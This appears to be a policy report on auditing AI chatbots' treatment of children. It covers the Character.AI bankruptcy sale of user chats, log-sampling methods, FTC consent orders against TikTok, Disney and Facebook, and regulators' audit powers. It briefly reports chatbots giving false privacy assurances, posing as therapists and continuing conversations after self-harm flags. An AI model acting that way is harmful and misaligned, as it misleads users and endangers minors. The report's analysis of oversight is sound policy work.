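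According to LegalReader, the company responded that safety was its highest priority and that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for under-18s in the US. It announced this change in October 2025, after limiting minors to a reviewed set of characters the previous December. Kentucky alleges that children still gain access with false birth dates, and that a remaining feature, Stories, shows them explicit relationships and violence. The company had described its restrictions as "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

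### The bankruptcy and the auction

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under Chapter 11, a company deals with its debts under court supervision and can sell its assets to pay them, and Character.AI's assets included its users' chats.

Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy prohibits passing on customers' personal information can sell it only in a way that fits the policy, or with the court's approval after the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman. Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, disagreed and called the policy "ambiguous".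 *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee's filing also quoted the chatbot, which had assured a user that it would not share their conversation without "explicit permission". That assurance was unfounded, as were the claims of the chatbot that posed as a therapist in outside tests.

On October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. By November 18 he had ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. In *Keeping Kids Safe*, Nguyen (2026) explained for Oregon's Department of Justice that Thomson's job is to advise the court on what a sale would mean for consumers' privacy. Her job doesn't include finding out what the chatbots told children.

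States had made a similar request the year before, when the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt holding the data of more than 15 million customers. Bloomberg Government's *Bankrupt 23andMe Needs Security Examiner for Data, 27 States Say* describes their call for an independent ombudsman to examine security as well as privacy. Chat logs are harder than genetic data to describe to a court in general terms, because they can contain almost anything.

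Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million for the platform. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported these details in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that, under the draft terms, users' chats would move to the buyer without further consent and Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

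In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the planned sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out their objections. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a profile, an IP address and, for users the company had flagged, an internal risk score. The buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell it. The states wanted the judge to reject the terms and, if any sale went ahead, to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

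The company announced the auction result on December 2. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The judge is due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close them around the end of the month.

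Character.AI disputes that this is a data sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also promises not to transfer under-18 users' accounts or associated data to the buyer.

That promise at least partly answers the states' most serious objection, but the company can leave out only the accounts it has identified as children's. The 2.1 million are accounts whose users declared that they were under 18, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. A 13-year-old who gave a false birth year therefore counts as an adult unless the company's age checks caught her. Similarly, someone who was 15 when Character.AI launched in September 2022 is now 19, and on a plain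 reading of the announcement, that account would transfer with everything its owner wrote at 15. The states' filing covers chats that users "created when they were minors", whatever their age now, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

### What the logs could have shown

Long before the first lawsuit, Character.AI could have searched its logs for the phrases that later triggered the helpline pop-up. It could have counted the accounts that used them, identified those registered to minors and read the characters' replies. The search would have missed children who used other words, but it would have found anyone who mentioned suicide plainly and often.

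Logs also make it easier to track changes in the chatbot, which is hard for outside testers. Old logs contain replies from earlier versions, so an auditor could compare the month before an update with the month after. The auditor could then rank characters by how often conversations with them went wrong. Character.AI had more than 100 million characters, and the harm may have been concentrated in a small number of them.

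Even basic facts about use are unclear to outsiders. Kentucky cites more than 20 million monthly users and 2 billion minutes of chat a month, or about 100 minutes a month each. The US Trustee's filing gives 12 million monthly users who typically spend two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month each. The two-hour figure may cover only days when people open the app, but that can't account for all of a gap this large. Character.AI could resolve the discrepancy with a single query of its records, split by age.

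The risk scores might have been the most useful record, but the public filings don't explain what they measured. They may have rated how likely a user was to be in danger, or only how likely the user was to break the rules. If they measured danger, an auditor could list the highest-scoring minors and check what the company did next for each. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, cite a similar record in their lawsuit against OpenAI. They allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that the conversations continued. Such flags show what a company's systems detected and when, which makes them evidence about the company as well as the chatbot.

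Logs also let an auditor measure what a filter misses. Suppose minors hold 100,000 conversations in a month and the filter flags 2,000 of them for self-harm. Reviewers read a random sample of the flagged conversations and another of the unflagged ones.

| | Conversations | Read by reviewers | Really about self-harm | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 490 |

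The filter caught about 1,200 of 1,690, or 71 percent. This share, called recall, is missing from eSafety's summary of Character.AI's answers. The estimate is rough because it depends on five conversations. The filter could plausibly have missed anywhere from 160 to 1,140, which puts recall between 51 and 88 percent. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and found 50, the range would narrow to roughly 65 to 77 percent. But strangers would have read more than 10,000 children's conversations, nearly all of them harmless and private.

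### Who was allowed to look

The company could have done all of this at any time, but parents had far fewer rights. COPPA lets a parent review the information a company holds on a child under 13. Sewell was 14, so the law gave his mother no right to see his chats while he was alive. The company's weekly email to parents left out the content of the chats.

State attorneys general could demand records, and Kentucky did. But they first needed a reason to ask. The states started after a death had become public, two years after the product launched, and no American regulator had a duty to check a sample of conversations before then.

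In their November objection, the states also allege that Character.AI told bidders about its safety failures and the legal trouble it could face, but did not tell the court, the states or users. Sellers normally warn buyers about liabilities, but here an investment firm considering a purchase may have known more about the risks to children than the officials responsible for protecting them.

### Deletion against evidence

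Companies can have legal duties both to delete children's data and to preserve it. COPPA forbids them to keep a child's data longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose for which they collected it, and settlements often require deletion, as Amazon's did over Alexa. But a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for destroying any. Auditors also depend on stored chats, since they can review a year-old conversation only if someone has kept it.

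COPPA's retention limit conflicts with keeping chats as evidence only in some cases. It covers children under 13, and Character.AI required its users to be at least 13. The pressure to delete a 15-year-old's chats therefore comes from state privacy laws, the company's own policy and ordinary decency. The limit also depends on why a company keeps the data. A company could probably list safety audits as a purpose in its retention policy, tell parents and set a deletion date, although no FTC case appears to have tested this.

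Some of the evidence, such as standing instructions, filter settings and the dates of model updates, contains no personal data, so a company could keep it indefinitely. The same is true of much of the paperwork on training. According to Jones, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records showing, in material respects, where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. The states have asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale, and those records are the obvious place to look to identify such models.

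The bankruptcy makes it hard to decide what to do with minors' stored chats. The company has promised that minors' accounts won't go to the buyer, but its announcement doesn't explain what will happen to them instead. Deleting the chats would please most parents, but it could destroy evidence in Kentucky's case and in any case another state brings later. Keeping them would leave the most sensitive conversations with a bankrupt company that has sold its business and has little money to protect them.

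### Keeping a sample

One way to reduce the conflict is to delete most conversations quickly and keep a small random sample for longer. If children hold 100,000 conversations a day and the company keeps 1 percent, it will have 30,000 after a month. If reviewers found no harmful conversations in that sample, the rule of three would suggest that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 conversations are harmful. Reading the whole sample would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per conversation.

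The company shouldn't choose which conversations are sampled. At the end of each month, a regulator could pick a secret number, and software could combine it with each conversation's ID to decide which conversations to keep. The company couldn't know in advance which ones would count. If it also had to report a running total of IDs, it couldn't easily drop bad conversations before the sample was drawn.

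Random sampling works well for measuring rates but poorly for preserving evidence about an individual child. Suppose a child mentions suicide in 55 separate conversations and the company keeps a random 1 percent of all conversations. It has only a 42 percent chance of keeping even one of the 55 (1 − 0.99^55), and her family's lawyer would need all of them. Keeping every flagged conversation for longer would help, but the company would still lose those the filter missed. Sampling whole accounts instead of single conversations would preserve slow changes over months, but it would expose the sampled children much more.

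In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by news organisations, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. That duty lasted until September. The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, although OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case. Removing names works less well for children's chats than for most data, because a child may mention her school, her teacher and her brother's football team in the same conversation.

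### Reading the chats inside the company

Auditors could also read conversations on the company's own machines, in a supervised room, and leave with only counts and notes. This would create no new copy of the conversations for a hacker to steal, and the company would not have to disclose children's data to anyone outside that room.

The weakness is that the company controls the inspection. In the same copyright case, lawyers for the news organisations searched OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided, and in November 2024 its engineers erased some of their search results. The lawyers did not think it was deliberate, but they lost a good deal of work. A company could also leave out a database, or slow an inspection down until the auditors ran out of time. Inspectors would need a complete list of the data stores, the right to choose what they read, and a report that the company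 can't edit.

Purely internal review is easier to arrange but much weaker as evidence. Snap, for example, kept a daily log of My AI's bad replies, and the public still doesn't know what was in it.

### Summaries that leave out the users

Software can also analyze the conversations so that people don't have to read them. In a method Anthropic has published, one model writes a short summary of each conversation that leaves out identifying details. Other software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts, and analysts see only the titles and sizes of the remaining groups.

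In June 2025 Anthropic used this method on about 4.5 million conversations with Claude. It found that 2.9 percent involved emotional support, advice or companionship, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than half a percent. Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10 percent of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. Claude's users have to be adults, so these figures don't show how children use chatbots, but Character.AI could have run the same analysis on its minors' accounts.

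That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week, an estimate no outside test could have produced.

The method is worst at finding rare harms, which is what an auditor of children's products most needs to do. Discarding small groups protects privacy, but a dangerous pattern involving a dozen children could disappear with them. False alarms are also a problem, as they are for age checks. If 0.15 percent of users are really at risk, and software catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else, only about 12 percent of the flagged users will be at risk. The number flagged would then be several times too high as an estimate of users at risk, unless someone corrected it by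 reading a sample of the original conversations. The company also still writes the questions, runs the model and decides whether to publish. Summaries can reduce the number of children's chats that strangers have to read, but strangers will still have to read some.

### An outside custodian

A company could instead send an encrypted sample of its logs to an independent custodian, while a court or regulator held the key. Neither the custodian nor the keyholder could read the chats alone. The company could not delete the sample when a lawsuit looked likely or train a new model on it, and the sample would not count among the company's assets if it went bankrupt.

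The custodian would attract attackers, as Discord's supplier of age checks did. Someone would have to pay it, and someone would have to decide when to use the key. COPPA might also require separate parental consent for the transfer, unless the custodian counted as helping to run the service. The hardest objection is moral, because children would have to accept that a copy of a conversation they or their parents had deleted might survive for a year or two in a place they had never heard of.

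I think that price is acceptable for a small sample with a fixed end date, and too high for a permanent archive of everything.

Character.AI's case calls for a more limited order. The judge could allow the sale on the condition that the under-18 accounts are held by a custodian until Kentucky's lawsuit and the other states' investigations end, and are then deleted. If each account held a megabyte of text, 2.1 million accounts would fit on one hard drive.

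## What happens after a settlement

Even if the judge in Character.AI's bankruptcy ordered a custodian to hold the under-18 accounts, somebody would still have to check that the company had handed over all of them. Every consent order likewise needs someone to check that the company is complying. In most children's privacy cases, the company does the routine checking and the government looks when it has a reason to, so an order that can bind a company for 10 or 20 years doesn't mean the government audits it throughout.

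### What an order usually contains

The 2019 order against Musical.ly, the video app that became TikTok, has most of the standard parts. The government had accused Musical.ly of collecting children's personal information without their parents' consent. The company agreed to pay $5.7 million, then the largest civil penalty the FTC had obtained in a children's privacy case. ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million to vacating a 2019 order* goes through the other terms, using the text that the parties proposed to the court:

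- The company may not break the COPPA Rule. This ban has no end date.
- It had to send the FTC a sworn compliance report after one year. For ten years it must also report certain changes to its corporate structure or contact details within 14 days.
- For ten years it must create certain records and keep each one for five years. They include evidence of compliance, complaints about its privacy practices, and a copy of each materially different screen through which it collected a child's information.
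- Officials can demand documents and testimony on 14 days' notice.

The order also required the company to destroy the personal information it already held on users under 13, unless a parent consented to the company keeping it. The company had until May 2019 to remove the accounts of users whose ages it couldn't identify.

A company that breaks a court order like this one risks being held in contempt, on top of the penalties for breaking COPPA. Breaking an order issued by the FTC rather than a court can bring civil penalties for each violation. Some orders also require an independent assessor. Musical.ly's did not, so nobody outside the company had a duty to test whether young children could still get in.

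### TikTok under the order

The Chinese company ByteDance had bought Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok in 2018, and the order still applied after the name change. The sworn report was due in March 2020. Seven weeks later, 20 campaign groups told the FTC that TikTok was breaking the order.

Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood's *Complaint and Request for Investigation of TikTok* (2020) drew its evidence from use of the app and from public websites. The groups found an account with 44,600 followers that appeared to belong to a seven-year-old and still showed videos from 2016. They had taken her age from a celebrity website, and a parent may have run the account, but they pointed out that TikTok had no way to get a parent's consent. They also signed up with a birth date under 13 and received a restricted account, then logged out, signed up again with an earlier birth year and got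 full access. Their lawyers had got past Musical.ly's age gate in much the same way in 2017, so the weakness remained after both the government's lawsuit and the order.

The FTC's investigation of TikTok began as a review of compliance with the 2019 order (Federal Trade Commission, 2024). The FTC referred a complaint to the Justice Department in June 2024, and the government sued on August 2, more than five years after the judge signed the order.

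The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint alleged that until at least late 2020, children could get past TikTok's age gate by trying again, and that until at least May 2022, they could skip it by logging in with an Instagram or Google account. TikTok called the resulting accounts "age unknown", and according to the FTC they eventually numbered in the millions. If that is right, TikTok kept creating the kind of account that the order had required it to remove by May 2019.

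The government also objected to how TikTok treated children after sign-up. Children who gave their real age went into Kids Mode, where they could watch videos but not post them or send messages. TikTok allegedly collected more data about them than it needed and shared some of it with Facebook and AppsFlyer, a marketing company, to win back children who had stopped using the app. Employees who checked whether an account belonged to a child spent an average of five to seven seconds on each one. In an online chat that Fortune (2024) dates to September 2021, a compliance employee warned that "we can get in trouble" because of COPPA.

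TikTok denied the allegations, arguing that many of them concerned past practices and were inaccurate or described problems it had already dealt with, according to Daily Journal's *Justice Department accuses TikTok of collecting children's data*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The case gives mixed evidence on whether consent orders work. The order gave the FTC a reason to investigate TikTok, and the investigation uncovered review times and staff messages that no outside tester could have seen. But campaigners using a phone had documented the retry problem in 2020. The company's sworn report may have described it too, yet the FTC took no public action on it for four years.

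According to the complaint, millions of children used TikTok, but the company had not kept the compliance records that the order required, so the government could not easily work out the scale of the violations. COPPA's maximum penalty depends on the number of violations, so a company that keeps poor records may face a smaller penalty than one that can document every mistake. If "millions" means at least two million children, even the full $400 million that TikTok later agreed to pay comes to at most $200 per child.

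### The $100 million clause

On August 21, 2026, the Justice Department announced that TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million if the court ended the 2019 order. The same day, the government asked the federal court in Los Angeles to end the order, with TikTok's consent. The department's announcement, *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026), describes the claims as "allegations only".

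The two sides were therefore arguing for the same result. Their main argument was that TikTok had changed. In January 2026, a new American-controlled joint venture had taken over its US business, leaving ByteDance with 19.9 percent. The government argued that the order now imposed duties on the new company that Congress had never required, and that the settlement and TikTok's new age checks made supervision unnecessary. It also argued that a court should not second-guess the executive branch's enforcement decisions. COPPA would still apply without the order.

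TikTok supported the request with a sworn statement from an employee, Camerin Hunt, which PPC Land (2026) describes. All new users must now enter a birth date. In 2023 and 2024 TikTok asked every user without a birth date on file to provide one, and banned those who didn't answer or were under 13. Software also looks for signs of young children in captions, profiles and direct messages, and two levels of human reviewers check the accounts it flags.

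These measures probably closed some of the gaps described in the 2024 complaint. But the drive to collect missing birth dates started about four years after the order's deadline for removing accounts of unknown age. TikTok also bans "tens of thousands" of suspected under-13 accounts, according to the statement, which includes no estimate of how many such accounts it misses or how many bans are mistaken. Without those figures, nobody could tell whether the new system had solved the problem the order was meant to address.

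A change of owner is a weak reason to end an order. As PPC Land points out, a successor company inherits its predecessor's duties, and this rule normally stops companies from escaping those duties by reorganising. Otherwise, an investor who bought a chatbot company could ask a court to cancel its child-safety obligations by arguing that someone else had caused the harm.

The government had resisted a similar request three years earlier, when X Corp., which had taken over Twitter under Elon Musk's ownership, asked to end or change a 2022 privacy order. X relied on the same court rule as the TikTok motion, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) shows. The government opposed the request in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), and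 the court denied it. The cases differ, in part because X had not offered to pay for its release.

Nobody opposed the TikTok motion in court. The main public objection came from Fairplay, which led the 2020 complaint under its former name. It called the payment "a drop in the bucket" and said the deal would free TikTok from monitoring without imposing any new duties.

In a tentative ruling on September 18, Judge George Wu wrote that without more detail the court could not determine that TikTok's privacy settlement was "a durable remedy" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). He also found that neither side had shown that the consent order's obligations had become unnecessary (Constantin, 2026, *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*). At a hearing on September 21, he refused to end the order on the Justice Department's request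 alone. Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports that he said the department had given him no information about why he should.

According to the Justice Department's announcement, only the last $100 million of the $400 million deal depended on ending the order, though MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) described the judge's refusal to end it as a rejection of the whole deal. No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so the order still stands. The judge's reasons allow the government to try again with better evidence.

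The size of the $100 million conditional payment suggests that supervision is more than a formality for companies. TikTok's ten-year reporting and record-keeping duties run until March 2029, so it was in effect offering about $40 million for each remaining year. That figure is rough, because ending the order would also have removed the permanent ban on breaking COPPA and the risk of contempt. The parties never explained how they arrived at the amount.

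On September 10, a Texas judge ruled that TikTok had misled consumers about its efforts to protect minors from inappropriate content, according to MLex's *TikTok violated state consumer protection law, Texas judge says* (2026). The federal cases never produced a ruling against the company. The Texas case concerned what TikTok told the public, so the ruling does not settle whether the company broke the 2019 order.

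### YouTube's labels and the Disney case

A consent order can also produce evidence against a company that never signed it. In September 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to the FTC and New York over claims that YouTube had collected data from children watching its videos. The order required YouTube to build a system that let channel owners identify videos made for children. YouTube began asking them to label their videos that winter, and it does not show personalised advertisements on videos labelled "Made for Kids".

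The labels created a dated record of how each creator had classified its videos, and anyone could compare that record with the videos. The government alleged that Disney had usually chosen one label for a whole channel instead of checking each video, so some children's videos were mislabeled. In mid-2020 YouTube told Disney that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 of them, including clips from *Frozen* and *Toy Story*, but Disney allegedly did not change its practice. The warning made it harder for Disney to claim that the wrong labels were an oversight.

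The labels were useful evidence because YouTube had its own reason to check them and Disney could not alter YouTube's records. Even so, the government did not sue Disney until September 2025, more than five years after the warning. The labels also could not show how many children had watched a video or what data YouTube had collected about each of them.

Besides paying $10 million, Disney must set up a programme to review whether its YouTube videos should be labelled as made for children. National Law Review's *Court Approves Order Requiring Disney to Pay $10MM* (2026) says this duty ends if YouTube either adopts technology that can determine the age or age category of all its users, or stops letting creators label videos this way.

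The exception makes some sense, because YouTube would not need a creator's label if it reliably knew that a viewer was nine. But the exception would replace a label that anyone can check with an age estimate that few people outside YouTube can check. A clause that depends on YouTube having age-estimation technology should also specify how often that technology may be wrong. Otherwise, Disney's duty could end while YouTube still mistook many nine-year-olds for adults.

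The labels would be harder to apply to chatbots. A video doesn't change after it is labeled, so a correct label stays correct. Character.AI could ask creators to mark which characters are suitable for 13-year-olds, but the same character might give one child a spelling lesson and start a sexual conversation with another. The label would show what the creator intended, and an auditor would still have to read what the character wrote.

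### Facebook's assessors

An FTC order finalised in 2012 required Facebook to have an independent professional assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC. Facebook's managers described the company's privacy controls and asserted that they worked, and PwC tested them.

That method can show whether a company trains its staff or reviews new features before release. It is worse at finding a danger that the managers left out of their description. PwC reported that Facebook's controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. In December 2015, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed users' data to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that the firm might have obtained the data of up to 87 million people. Large parts of the public copy of PwC's report are blacked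 out, so outsiders can't tell whether PwC knew about the incident.

In July 2019 the government accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019) asked a court to approve the deal. The new terms addressed several weaknesses of the old assessments. The FTC must approve the assessor and can remove it, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. The assessor must gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely mainly on what managers tell it. Facebook still pays the assessor, which gives it some reason to avoid offending the company, but it would also lose the work if it lost the FTC's approval.

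The stricter terms may have helped. In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and cited them when it proposed to stop the company, now called Meta, from profiting from the data of under-18s. Meta fought the proposal in court. The two assessments are hard to compare directly because Facebook's programme and the FTC's leadership both changed between them. Still, the second assessment gave the FTC findings it could act on, which the first, a clean report issued during a scandal, did not.

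In 2022, Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to pay a $275 million children's privacy penalty and accept regular independent audits. It also had to turn voice and text chat off by default for children and teenagers. An outsider can check that default in a few minutes by opening a child's account. Regulators' orders so far give assessors little guidance on how to judge a product whose behaviour changes from one conversation to the next.

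### What an assessor of a chatbot would have to check

An assessor who checked only privacy controls would miss harmful replies, so assessing a chatbot would take different records and different tests.

The assessor would need to know which configurations children had used. Musical.ly's order required copies of each materially different screen that collected a child's information. Because a chatbot can change while its screen stays the same, an equivalent duty would require a log of every materially different configuration, with the dates when it was live and the share of users who received it. The assessor should verify this log. It could take a digital fingerprint of the instructions and filter settings running on the company's servers at random times and check whether they matched the latest entry.

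An assessor would also have to check whether the company tested each change before release. Suppose a company makes 104 weekly updates to its chatbot between two assessments and skips its child-safety tests on five of them. An assessor who checked ten updates at random would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. Checking 50 would raise the chance to about 97 percent. Checking test records is fairly cheap and doesn't require anyone to read a child's messages.

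Test records can show that the company followed its procedure, but not that the procedure protects children. To check that, the assessor would have to choose its own sample of minors' conversations, including ones the filter had not flagged, and run test conversations on accounts with months of saved notes. It would also need to measure how many children the company's age checks had misclassified as adults. The order should set the standard in advance, such as no more than one harmful conversation in 10,000, and define "harmful". If it only required "reasonable" safeguards, the company and its assessor would decide between themselves how many harmful conversations were acceptable.

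An assessor could also check what the company does after a warning. They could take 100 cases in which the software flagged a minor's messages for self-harm and check whether the chatbot changed its replies, whether the child saw a helpline number, and whether an employee looked at the conversation if the messages continued. A company could have an accurate filter and still do nothing useful with its results. The orders against Musical.ly and Amazon required the companies to keep records of complaints or deletion requests from parents, but a child in danger may never complain, and the parents may not know about the danger.

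An order against an app maker usually doesn't bind the outside company that supplies its model. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the app maker can't log the change or test it in advance. An order could require the app maker to use only suppliers that promise notice of changes and allow the assessor to inspect the relevant records. Small companies would have little power to negotiate such terms, so some might have to change suppliers or stop serving children.

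Assessments every two years would also be much too infrequent. If a fault appeared the week after an assessor's visit and led to 100 dangerous conversations a day, about 72,000 would take place before the next visit. A better schedule would include a new assessment whenever the company changed the model or substantially rewrote its instructions, and a check of a small sample of conversations every month in between. The company would pay more than Facebook did for each conversation it checked, but it could keep the cost down by changing the children's version of its chatbot less often.

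## The audit powers regulators have and those proposed

Most chatbot companies have never signed a consent order, so no assessor visits them. To find out how their products treat children, officials must rely on existing statutory powers. These usually give officials access to a company's documents and staff, and only a few give them access to the chatbot itself.

### FTC demands

The FTC demanded information from OpenAI in 2023, from seven chatbot makers in its 6(b) study, and from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. It can obtain almost any of a company's written records and require the company to answer new questions in writing. But it does not routinely inspect companies, and nothing in COPPA or Section 5 expressly requires a company to open an account for investigators or run a test they have designed.

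The answers also matter only if the agency is willing to act on them. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, called privacy a "secondary characteristic" of many products, less important to buyers than price or function. The FTC has to show that a false claim is material in a deception case, and false claims about privacy may therefore be less likely to meet that test. Mufarrige directs the agency's consumer protection work but was speaking for himself, and about products in general. His reasoning would weaken a case about a chatbot's privacy policy more than a case about a claim that the chatbot is safe for children, because safety is a main reason to choose a children's product.

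### British powers

An assessment notice gives the ICO broader powers than the information notice it sent to Snap. It lets ICO staff enter a company's premises, examine its documents and equipment, watch how it processes data, and interview employees.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added two powers. The ICO can require people who work or used to work for a company to attend an interview, and it can make a company pay for an expert's report on a question the ICO sets. The company nominates the expert, but the ICO can reject the nominee and pick someone else. In the Snap case, an expert could have measured how often My AI treated 14-year-olds as adults.

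These powers exist to enforce data protection law, so the ICO would have to connect a chatbot's harmful reply to the use of a child's data. In February 2026 it opened investigations into X and xAI over xAI's chatbot Grok (unrelated to Curio's toy of the same name), which people had used to make sexualised images of others. It does not appear to have announced a compulsory audit of any chatbot's conversations with children.

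Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, has the stronger powers for this purpose. It can require a service to perform a test and hand over the results, and it can remotely watch a service's systems working in real time. It can also enter premises and commission an expert's report at the company's expense. To help a coroner investigate a child's death, it can demand information about the child's use of a service, and the 2025 Act lets it order services to preserve that information.

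The Online Safety Act regulates services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Character.AI falls within it because users share the characters they make. A chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service. A companion app that only offers one-to-one chats with a bot may fall outside the Act.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 but said it could not investigate the images people made with the separate Grok app. The next month the government promised to extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties alone would not cover much of the advice that worries parents, such as a strict diet for a ten-year-old.

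### European powers

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can interview staff, inspect premises, and order access to the databases and algorithms of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must also pay for a yearly independent audit by an auditor they choose. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study risks, including risks to minors.

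A chatbot comes under these rules if it is part of a very large platform or if the Commission designates it as one. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well over the threshold for designation, but most companion apps are far too small. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and then opened a formal investigation. A retention order protects evidence that a company might otherwise delete before anyone asks for it.

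The AI Act gives the European Commission the most direct power to test models. The Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model through an API or its source code. It can use outside experts to do this. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and it does not appear to have published an evaluation of a chatbot used by children.

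Evaluating the model alone could still underestimate the risk in an app built on it, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests of ChatGPT suggested.

### California's chatbot laws

American states have written rules specifically for chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break.

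SB 243 gives officials very little information. From July 2027, companies must send an annual report, without personal information, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early version would have required companies to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. It also required regular independent audits with a public summary. Under the enacted law, companies report the number of referrals to crisis services and describe their procedures, but audits aren't required. According to CalMatters (2025), one technology trade group moved from opposing the bill to supporting it after such changes, while child-safety groups moved the other way.

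In 2026 California passed a stronger law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, which OpenAI supported, on September 10 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Most of its duties start on July 1, 2027 (text published by CalMatters, 2026). Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, a company must assess the risk that it will harm children, summarise the results of its tests and reduce the risks it finds.

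The law also deletes SB 243's specific duties toward minors. On a plain reading, those duties end on January 1, 2027, six months before most of their replacements begin.

Lawmakers considerably weakened the auditing rules over the summer. The June version appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

| | June version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
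| Frequency of audits | Every year | Every two years, starting by 2029, and before any major change that raises the risk to children |
| Attorney general receives | The full report | A summary; the full report only "for cause" |
| Researchers receive | Anonymised, combined audit data | Nothing |
| Public receives | An annual report by the attorney general | A high-level summary from each company |
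| Risk assessment includes | Data from actual use | Results of the company's tests |

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue do not need an audit until 2032. The delay does not apply to OpenAI, Google, Meta or Snap, but it probably covers the makers of nearly every specialist companion app, including Nomi.

The law gives the auditors a right to see documents but does not expressly let them read children's conversations or test the chatbot. A company can also forbid them to take notes or remove copies. Their report has to describe the company's safeguards and the company's own tests of them, so a company whose tests missed a danger could still get a clean report. The company then summarises the report for the attorney general, and an executive confirms the summary, though not under penalty of perjury.

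The law gives officials no new right to test a chatbot either. They can still open accounts, as Utah's investigators did. The law also requires companies to turn off memory between conversations for children unless a parent turns it on, with looser rules from age 16. A new test account would then behave much more like one that a real 13-year-old has used for three months.

### NetChoice v. Bonta

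California had tried once before to make companies assess risks to children. Its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022, borrowed from Britain's Children's Code. Under the act, a business had to write a DPIA before launching a new feature on an online service that children were likely to use, plan how to reduce any serious risks, and give the DPIA to the attorney general on request.

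NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the law took effect. It brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to block a law in general rather than only as it applies to one company. In 2023 a federal judge blocked the whole law while the case continued, and the state appealed.

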